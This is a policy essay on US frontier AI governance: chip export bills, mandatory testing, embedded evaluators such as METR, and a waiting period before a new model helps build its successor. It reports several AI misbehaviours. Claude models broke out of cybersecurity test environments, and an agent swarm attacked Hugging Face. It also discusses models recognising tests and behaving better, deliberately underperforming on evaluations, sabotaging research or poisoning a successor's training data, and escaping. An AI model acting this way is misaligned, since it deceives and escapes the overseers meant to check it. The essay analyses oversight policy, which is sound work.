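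The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The most important suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, which US export law doesn't automatically reach. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line with America's. If they didn't, the US government would have to impose its own controls on the foreign companies, using a rule that covers goods made abroad with American technology. The restrictions would apply to China as a whole, because companies on a banned list can buy through front companies or reorganize under new names. An earlier text would have forbidden ASML and others from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has reason to resist.

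Lawmakers have attached all three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July the Senate's version included them, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced its own versions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. Support grew in November, when Huang briefly stepped down over a relationship with a businesswoman. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as seeing a "developing consensus" for limits on chip exports.

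On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the three bills in the final text of the defence bill. As of December 5 none of the three was law, because both houses still had to pass the defence bill and President Trump had to sign it. They could still fail. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove a similar measure from the same annual bill. But Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Nvidia has less influence in Washington than it had a year ago.

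If the bills pass, the provisions on remote access and smuggling could reduce Chinese developers' computing power within months. The restrictions on chipmaking machines would work more slowly, because Chinese factories can keep using the machines they already have. The MATCH Act would therefore do more to preserve an American lead in 2029 than to lengthen today's lead.

### How much delay the lead can cover

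The AI Futures Project's model, whose results Lifland reports, predicts that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept up their present speed, American companies would still reach both milestones before them, with a lead of about four months at the first and one to two and a half months at the second. If the lead were only three months, American companies would still automate AI research first, but Chinese developers would be first to automate nearly all white-collar work.

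Amodei's reply therefore works at least for the initial waiting period he proposes, unless the lead is very short, and it works even better for Anthropic's 14-day wait. But he also wants a government agency to be able to lengthen the legally required wait substantially, and each extension would use up more of the lead.

The "extra year or two" that he hoped for in September is much harder to cover. If new controls halved the speed of Chinese developers, a six-month lead would cover a delay of about a year. Moonshot's forecast suggests an effect of roughly this size, if the time between releases is a fair measure of progress and other Chinese developers would be slowed as much. For the lead to cover two years, the controls would have to cut their speed to a quarter of its present level. The ban in the AI Overwatch Act could also expire before two years were up.

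The United States could delay by the full amount in these figures only if it were willing to give up its whole lead. A government that feared losing the race would want to keep some of that lead, partly because it cannot know exactly how far along the Chinese developers are. The safe delay is therefore shorter than the lead, though nobody in this debate has estimated by how much.

### The case for an agreement with China

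If Lifland and his colleagues are right that safety takes many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", chip controls would not give a purely domestic slowdown enough time. The lead would run out before alignment was solved, and the United States would have to either speed up again with more dangerous models or let China pass. An agreement that both countries slow down would remove that choice, because the time available would no longer depend on the lead. China would have a reason to join, since an AI that escaped American control would endanger people in China too.

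Their fallback if negotiations fail, slowing development while trying to hold China back, is close to what Amodei recommends now. The main disagreement is about whether to try hard for a deal first, which depends on how much time alignment needs. Someone who expects it to need two years can hope to gain most of that time through chip controls and careful use of the lead, but someone who expects ten needs China's cooperation, however difficult that is to get.

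So far the two governments have done little that resembles such a deal. They discussed distillation in July, when Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In September Xi Jinping came to the United States on a state visit. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Democrats were pressing Trump at the time over his dealings with Xi. That month the White House also took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauds these steps in a footnote. A hotline could help if a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into Chinese systems, because American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But it would not limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other.

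The chip bills could make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing denounced them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Restrictions can be useful in a negotiation if the president can offer to lift them, but Trump would probably have less to offer if the ban were law. On the other hand, China has more to gain from a mutual slowdown if it is falling further behind than if it expects to catch up.

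Tracking could also help with verification, which Amodei acknowledges is a serious challenge. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so knowing where those chips are would tell inspectors where to look for forbidden training runs. The Chip Security Act would create location records only for exported American chips. An agreement would also have to cover the chips that Huawei makes in China and those already in American data centres, and each government would have to let the other check.

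## Risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators

Amodei's first three principles, on risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, would give the US government and the public some information about how dangerous American companies' models are and how carefully the companies are handling them. An inspector could use chip records to find where a company might be training a model, but not to learn either of these things. Lifland and his colleagues, who disagree with much of the essay, support all three principles.

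### Assessing risks before release

A developer would have to carry out a risk assessment whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Anthropic had long asked for such assessments at commercial release, so the timing is new. Amodei wants them to cover alignment, security, and the monitoring meant to catch a misbehaving model. The developer would also have to tell the public about serious incidents involving the model.

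An assessment at the start of training can only be a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. The company can reason from its earlier models and describe the precautions it has in place. By the time of internal deployment, the company has a finished model, which it can test before giving the model access to the company's own code and computers.

The nearest precedent is SB 53, a law that California passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company asked only for transparency at that stage because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. Companies would disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents, and legislators could later use this evidence to write more precise rules. Amodei thinks it is now time to write those rules.

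As enacted, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model.

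California's rules therefore already cover more than public release, but they follow a fixed schedule. A company could use a new model for two months to help build the next one before the state received a summary of the risks. Amodei's proposal would require the company to finish its assessment when that use begins. It would also make serious incidents public, whereas California's office receives reports in confidence and publishes only anonymized summaries. Much would depend on the definition of "serious". SB 53 defines critical incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would qualify.

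Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses several complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A law based on his first principle would remove some of that flexibility.

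### What companies find when they check themselves

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an idea of what a thorough assessment looks like. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic bases its case on several separate claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that its researchers have missed severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour. It also expects its monitoring and controls to prevent much of the harm that could still occur. Each claim has to hold for the conclusion to be convincing, and Anthropic acknowledges several ways they could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than its researchers believe, and behave better when they do.

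The report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. It had also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after finding a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but it had been assessing the risk for most of a year on a false assumption about its own safeguards.

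Companies can overlook incidents in the same way. In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins by its Claude models, all during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass, and found no other cases as serious. The public heard about the fourth incident about eight months after it happened, and might have waited longer if nobody outside the company had been about to read the transcripts. A duty to disclose incidents should therefore specify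 how thoroughly a company must search for them.

Disclosure also leaves the company free to interpret events in its own favor. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the models had misaligned goals. The test environment was misconfigured, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation. But the evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic chose the interpretation that suited it, then later backed away from it. Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

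### Mandatory tests and the power to block

Under the second principle, government agencies, or organisations that they license, would rigorously test frontier models, so developers would no longer have the final say on their own models. Amodei set out a more detailed version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That version would apply to models above a threshold of computing power and cover four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

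He described two ways to organise the testing. The government could do it itself, as it does with aircraft, or it could authorise and inspect private organisations that test models against set standards, an approach called "regulatory markets". Private testers could probably recruit specialists more easily than a federal agency, which has to compete with the AI companies' salaries. But if developers could choose between testers, the testers would have an incentive to please them.

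Some outside testing already happens voluntarily. In September, METR (2026) evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, using the kind of access that programmers have and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, mainly because of its performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic was allowed to review and edit METR's summary before it appeared in Anthropic's documentation of the model. A mandatory system would presumably not let the developer do this. It would also need a rule about when a result for an early version counts for the finished model.

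The tests themselves are a bigger problem. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores are of little use for measuring further progress. Testers can still report failures, but a pass is much less informative, particularly if the model could tell it was being tested.

Amodei wants the government to be able to act on the results. It could block a commercial release if a model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", and could also block internal deployment or even training. The last two powers go further than his earlier proposal, which concerned deployment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he now suggests new legislation could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards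 for Super Intelligence, to determine when a pause is warranted. Blocking could also slow the whole field, as an alternative to capping the computing power that companies use for research. How much the government had to prove first would matter a good deal, and critics thought that a draft bill of Anthropic's from October required far too much proof.

An administration could abuse this power by holding up a company that had annoyed it and letting a friendlier one proceed. Anthropic, which has clashed with the Department of War, has reason to worry about this. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The law could, for instance, set deadlines, require written reasons and give companies a right of appeal.

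Lifland doubts that any process can eliminate contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. If a model broke out of its test environment in three trials out of a thousand, everyone could agree on the number and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. That depends on how many copies of the model will run, what they could reach if they got out, and whether the company's monitoring would catch them in time. Aviation regulators can use decades of accident records to settle comparable questions, but an AI regulator would have only a handful of incidents, mostly involving outdated models.

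Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives further grounds for this doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She also thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could get even a few months ahead, because AI research might suddenly speed up.

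Lifland nevertheless supports the power to block. He sees "many huge problems" with it, but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities on the public's behalf. Current practice seems the right comparison, since it also relies on contested judgement calls. Companies now make those calls in private and earn money if they go ahead. A fair process would not improve the science, but it would move the decision to someone without a stake in the launch and require them to explain it.

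Blocking would be hardest to do well at the start of training, when officials would have only forecasts to rely on. They would also have to trust the company's account of what it was training, unless someone inside the company could check it.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would independently assess whether its safety practices and risk controls were adequate and verify that they worked as the company described.

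An ordinary outside tester receives a finished model and some documents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, observe decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to staff. They can then notice problems that the company has missed or would rather not mention. For example, a tester who asks only for the results of a safety test may never learn that engineers wanted to run it again but ran out of time.

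METR has gone furthest in this role. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

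Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing engineered pandemics. Accenture is involved through Faculty, its specialist AI business, whose work includes red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), assessing alignment and testing safeguards. SecureBio's expertise is relevant to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

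Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes the present arrangement sound stronger than it is, and not only because METR can't impose the penalties that Karpf mentioned. Examiners at a large American bank work for the government, and the bank can't choose or remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even bank supervisors don't always use their powers in time. The Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR does have the advantage of publishing its findings, while bank examiners mostly have to keep theirs confidential.

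### METR's review of the August risk report

On October 20 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the company's August report. The review is a useful test of what outsiders can establish, partly because METR had much less access then than its embedded team has now. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions in response to its comments.

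Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

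METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself. A model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is safe even if it is badly aligned, but that reassurance stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them. The review therefore gives little support for expecting the next model to be safe too.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still agreed that the risk was low. The public now knows that the published report gave too favourable a picture of one important safeguard, which outsiders could not have discovered from the report itself. But readers have to trust the reviewers on this, because they can't judge for themselves how weak the monitoring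 is.

The reviewers also could not find out anything that Anthropic had failed to write down, which is the best argument for embedding evaluators in the company. They could not have known about an eleven-month gap in a classifier until the company noticed it.

METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report showed it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. Even a modest review can catch such errors, which a company's own staff may be less inclined to look for.

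### What deeper access adds

METR's next assessments show how much more it could do with high access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive internal data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published on November 5. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but it thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding is important because it means the warning may have come several months late. METR would have struggled to reach this finding without seeing how the company's researchers use their models.

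In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

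Cotra argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists without a stake in going faster could join the debate about safety standards, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. The November redactions make all of this harder. But Anthropic's stated reason for them is hard to dismiss, at least for anyone who supports pacing. A detailed public account of how a leading company has sped up its research would help other companies speed up theirs. One remedy would be to let a government agency or a second evaluator read the unredacted version and report whether it supports the conclusions.

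Evaluators with full access can still be unsure what the evidence means. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. Embedded evaluators would therefore still face the contested judgement calls that Lifland describes. Cotra thinks the talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather outside investigators produced new evidence about the risks, as scientists do.

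Her criticism applies more to claims that risk is low than to promises about conduct. Someone with access to a company's systems can check fairly reliably whether staff used a new model for a forbidden purpose during a waiting period, or whether they ran a safety test before deployment. So embedded evaluators will probably be better at enforcing Amodei's speed limit than at judging whether it is low enough.

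### Who pays and appoints the evaluators

Anthropic chose all of its present evaluators. In its October update, it listed its criteria, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence from the company, such as not holding its shares. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Those criteria are sensible, but Anthropic still decides who meets them.

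The evaluators' financial arrangements differ. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by being critical. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the leading developers. Readers of its evaluators' reports can't rule out that they will be lenient toward Anthropic.

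Unpaid evaluators won't be able to cover a whole industry. If every frontier company had to host a team the size of METR's that kept up with each new model, someone would have to pay many scarce specialists. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The simplest solution is for each developer to hire a licensed evaluator, but even a licensed evaluator might try to please the developer paying it. Credit rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The US government officially recognized the agencies, yet they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

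Congress could avoid this by charging developers a fee and having an agency use it to pay evaluators the agency assigns. The US regulator of national banks is similarly funded by fees from the banks but sends its own examiners. An agency could also rotate the teams so that evaluators don't spend years among the same colleagues and come to share their views. Developers would probably object to letting in evaluators they hadn't chosen, especially ones who had just come from a competitor, and the law would need strict confidentiality rules.

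Who appoints an evaluator may matter more than who pays it. METR took no fee for its work on Mythos 5.2, but it depends on Anthropic for desks, equipment and access to the company's systems. Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement after a damaging report. Under the third principle, it would have to let evaluators in even if it disliked their last report.

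## The waiting period before a new model helps build its successor

Under Amodei's fourth principle, nobody could use a new frontier model to make future models more capable until 60 to 90 days after a company trains it. This would give embedded evaluators a clear rule to check. Amodei calls it a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the stage at which models build their successors without people.

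### A line between everyday help and full RSI

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies have for years used models to make mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. He calls this "mundane and unremarkable" but says full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company".

Scientific American reports that Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Its engineers' quarterly output has also grown roughly eightfold within a few years. A law against all AI help with AI research would therefore stop most of the programming at a company like Anthropic.

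A law that only forbade full recursive self-improvement (RSI) might apply too late. A company can hand over a little more of the work each month, letting a model write the code for an experiment, then choose the experiment, then plan the next training run. Each step looks small, so officials who wanted to stop this at the right moment would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. That is hard to define, because people are technically still in charge even if a tired employee approves all five hundred research decisions a model makes in a day.

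Amodei's rule would regulate when a company may use a new model for research, instead of how much of the research the model may do. A company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" for this work, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the legal framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

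The rule only forbids using the model to help build its successor, so staff could still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period allows both, according to Parekh. This exception would have to be narrow, because a company in a hurry could describe a lot of research as safety work.

The rule treats routine coding and full RSI alike: it prohibits both during the wait and allows both afterwards. Under the waiting period alone, a model that could build its successor unaided could start doing so on day 91. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep extending the wait for that model, or the government would have to block its internal use under the second principle. The law should therefore specify which test results would lead to an extension.

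### The control rod

Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, and the reaction could grow out of control if nothing absorbed any of them. Operators lower control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the reactor and adjust them to keep the power steady.

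A better AI model speeds up research, which brings the next model sooner, which speeds up research again. The waiting period adds a fixed delay to each round of this cycle. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, the cycle can repeat only about four times a year, however fast the models work. Without the rule, the rounds could keep getting shorter.

Amodei argues that even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting to improve the next generation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A one-day delay would also do that, but whether the wait improves safety depends on what people learn about the model during it.

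Testers could check, among other things, whether a model would sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk as a reason for a similar rule, proposed in August. Under that rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would delay the use of models able to do such damage. Nine months is at least three times as long as Amodei's initial wait, so it would give testers more time but use up much more of any lead over China.

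Some dangerous behaviour may be hard to find in 60 days. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more capable models to have more problems that short tests miss, such as problems that appear in swarms, on long tasks, or when a model has memory. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, and a test of a single agent could easily have missed how they would behave together. This is a good argument for letting the agency lengthen the wait as models improve.

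### One model's path through the wait

Suppose a company finishes training Model B on March 1, 2027, under a 90-day wait. Its previous best, Model A, has already completed its wait, and researchers are starting work on Model C.

| Date | Stage | What staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 1 | Training of Model B | Use Model A to help build Model B, and test early versions of Model B |
| March 1 | Training ends and the wait begins | Start using Model B once the company has completed its risk assessment for internal use |
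| March 1 to May 30 | Waiting period | Test Model B, study its alignment, look for security flaws with it and give it ordinary office work, but not use it to write code, design experiments or produce training data for Model C |
| April 30 | Day 60 | Begin using Model B on Model C, if the law had set the shorter wait |
| May 30 | Day 90 | Use Model B on Model C |
| August 28 | Day 180 | Begin using Model B on Model C, if the agency had doubled the wait |

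During the wait, the company could also sell access to Model B, unless the government blocked its release. Researchers could keep using Model A for everything, including work on Model C.

In the example, everyone agrees on the day training ends. In practice, developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep adjusting the model afterwards. To settle the date, annawang proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. The waiting period for a checkpoint starts when the auditor receives its hash. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so a company could not pass off a new model as one whose hash it filed months ago.

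In annawang's version, staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until its wait was over. An accountant couldn't use Model B for a spreadsheet, even though this wouldn't speed up research. But an auditor who found Model B being used for office work in April could identify a violation without asking what the work was for. The wait would start at 10 days, probably because the rule restricts so much more, and might later rise to 90.

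A separate waiting period for each checkpoint would also delay repairs. If engineers fixed a dangerous flaw in Model B on day 80, the corrected version would be a new checkpoint, and its waiting period would start from the beginning. Annawang therefore lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific emergency incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the decision. For less urgent repairs, a lawmaker could let the original waiting period continue if the auditor agreed that the change did not make the model more capable.

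### Hard cases

#### A series of small upgrades

Whether a model's capabilities are "significantly greater" depends on what they are compared with. Suppose a law sets the threshold at five points on some scale of capability. If officials compared each version with the one before, a company that improved its model by two points every month would never have to wait. After five months, the model would be ten points better and would have been helping with research all along.

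Annawang's solution is to compare each version with the last model that completed its wait. The third upgrade would then take the total to six points and trigger the rule. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was below the threshold would face a penalty, and a minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. These additions are sensible but depend on accurate measurement. A company could make a new model look weaker by testing it badly, and models might do worse on purpose if they recognized the test.

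A rule based on age would make this threshold unnecessary. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define a lag as a requirement to do AI research only with models that are at least a certain number of months old, or with models no more capable than those. If age alone counted, even a two-point upgrade would have to wait. They distinguish a lag from a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed capability level from doing AI research. A freeze comes closer to achieving Amodei's aim, since a model above that level could not start building its successor just because enough time had passed. But someone would have to choose the right level in advance and decide when to raise it.

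#### Training data from the new model

During the waiting period, Model B could solve thousands of programming problems, and the company could train Model C on the solutions. This would pass Model B's abilities to its successor even if no researcher asked it for advice. Amodei's proposal seems to rule this out, since it forbids using the model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) likewise counts generating or filtering data as capabilities work.

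A company might still generate the data in March, save it until June, and then argue that it didn't use the data during the wait. The rule should go by the date the model produced the data. Otherwise the company would start June with 90 days' worth of data from the model.

Customer conversations are a less obvious source of training data. If Model B is on sale during its waiting period, it will produce a huge number of answers for ordinary users, and some could end up in Model C's training data. Dean and Larsen propose a separate category for customer use that feeds back into training, even when the answers are paraphrased first. For the waiting period to work, the law would have to forbid training on these answers too, or at least on those produced before the wait ended.

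Modern training often has a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, so continuing to train Model B could, on a strict reading, count as using it to improve a future model. Annawang does not count training a checkpoint's own weights as use, partly because a ban on further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. A ban could also lead to a sudden jump in capability later, because researchers would keep finding better training methods and then apply them all at once.

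#### Safety research that also raises capability

Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both easier to control and more useful for research. Better tools for finding out what a model is thinking could also show engineers how to make it smarter. Dean and Larsen class work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Under that definition, researchers could not use Model B for much of the alignment work that the waiting period should make time for. A looser definition would let a company continue most of its capabilities research by finding a safety benefit in it.

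Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot give a precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large gains in capability from permitted work. Lifland and colleagues suggest a different safeguard in their August proposals on computing power. Auditors would check that companies published the code and results of anything they counted as safety work, with limited exceptions, instead of having to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company would then have less reason to disguise valuable research as safety work, because its competitors would get it too. But publication would also spread any advance in capability to everyone else.

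One compromise on the waiting period might be to let the company do mixed research with Model B but forbid it to apply the results to Model C before May 30. Alignment researchers could then start at once. The barrier would be imperfect, since researchers would remember any good ideas they had in the meantime, but remembering an idea is much less useful than having thousands of agents develop it.

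#### Continued use of the previous model

Under Amodei's rule, researchers may keep using Model A throughout the wait. Gould and Bostock point out that Model A, the best model already in use, is only slightly behind Model B, so the wait delays progress by much less than its length suggests. The company loses only the difference between Model A's help and Model B's, which makes the rule easier for companies to accept but also weaker. A longer wait would leave them using an older model and increase that difference.

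### Patel's amendment

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. If the company in the example released Model B on April 15, it would have to wait until July 14 to use it on Model C. If it didn't release Model B, it could not use it on Model C at all.

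Patel's main argument is that a company should release a model to the public before using it to build its successor, because public release is the smaller risk. He compares a company that thinks a model too dangerous for the public but trusts it with RSI to someone who won't take a pit bull to the park but leaves it at home with the baby. In public use, a model might help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. A model that helps build its successor could poison the training data or leave weaknesses that would help the successor, an even more dangerous model, escape.

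He also expects companies to become more secretive without such a rule. To release a model, they have to build safeguards, arrange secure cloud services and deal with lawyers, which takes effort away from making the next one. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, which estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. If that continues, customers will matter less and less to the company's plans. Under Patel's amendment, the public and the government would at least see the leading companies' new models before the companies used them to build their successors.

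The obvious objection is that Patel's amendment rewards companies for releasing dangerous models. Each day a company spent improving its safeguards would delay its researchers' use of the model by a day. A company worried about falling behind might release the model with weak protection against misuse, just to start the waiting period sooner. Patel says companies should take the time to make a model honest and build proper safeguards before releasing it, but his amendment gives them a reason not to. It would be much safer alongside Amodei's second principle, because the government could block a release it considered too risky, and the waiting period would not start.

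Patel argues that if the best models are already too dangerous to release, as some people think, they are even less fit for RSI, because the problems a company has to solve before public release are a subset of the ones it has to solve before RSI. This is convincing for a model that might act badly on its own, but less so for misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be dangerous in public because a few of its many users want to make a weapon, while the company's researchers presumably don't. A company could therefore reasonably trust a model in research and still keep it from the public.

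Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Under the amendment, that pause would also keep the models out of capabilities research, even if Anthropic found nothing wrong with their alignment. People who want AI development to slow down may welcome this added delay, but it would make a company less willing to hold back a model that might help someone build a weapon.

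AdamYedidia is now much more favourable to releasing powerful models, but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be much evidence that a model is safe for RSI. Another of Patel's suggestions strengthens that doubt. He thinks companies might train released models to refuse frontier AI research, to keep foreign competitors from using an American model for RSI during the wait. The public would then test the model on everything except the work that worries Patel most. Refusals also wouldn't prevent distillation, since a competitor can learn from a model's answers on ordinary subjects.

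### Checking that companies comply

An auditor would need to know when the waiting period began, which model was running, and what people were using it for. Annawang's hashes would establish the date and let the auditor recognize the model, but they wouldn't show how it was being used. That matters most under Amodei's rule because he would allow internal uses other than helping to build the model's successor.

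Dean and Larsen describe records that could fill much of this gap. A company would log every job on its computers, with the user, the type of chip, the time and the computing power used. For jobs that run a model inside the company, the log would also identify the model and link to any AI research jobs it started. If an engineer asked Model B on March 20 to start an experiment for Model C, the log would link that use of Model B to the experiment. The company would use AI and human reviewers to sort its work into capabilities research and everything else, and a third-party auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a summary every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work.

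Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay in internal deployment cannot be verified without audited accounts of computing power, because a company could do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. For example, it could rent chips from a cloud provider and run the new model there. Embedded evaluators would have some chance of noticing, since the company would have to copy the weights out and its researchers' ideas would suddenly improve without a clear explanation.

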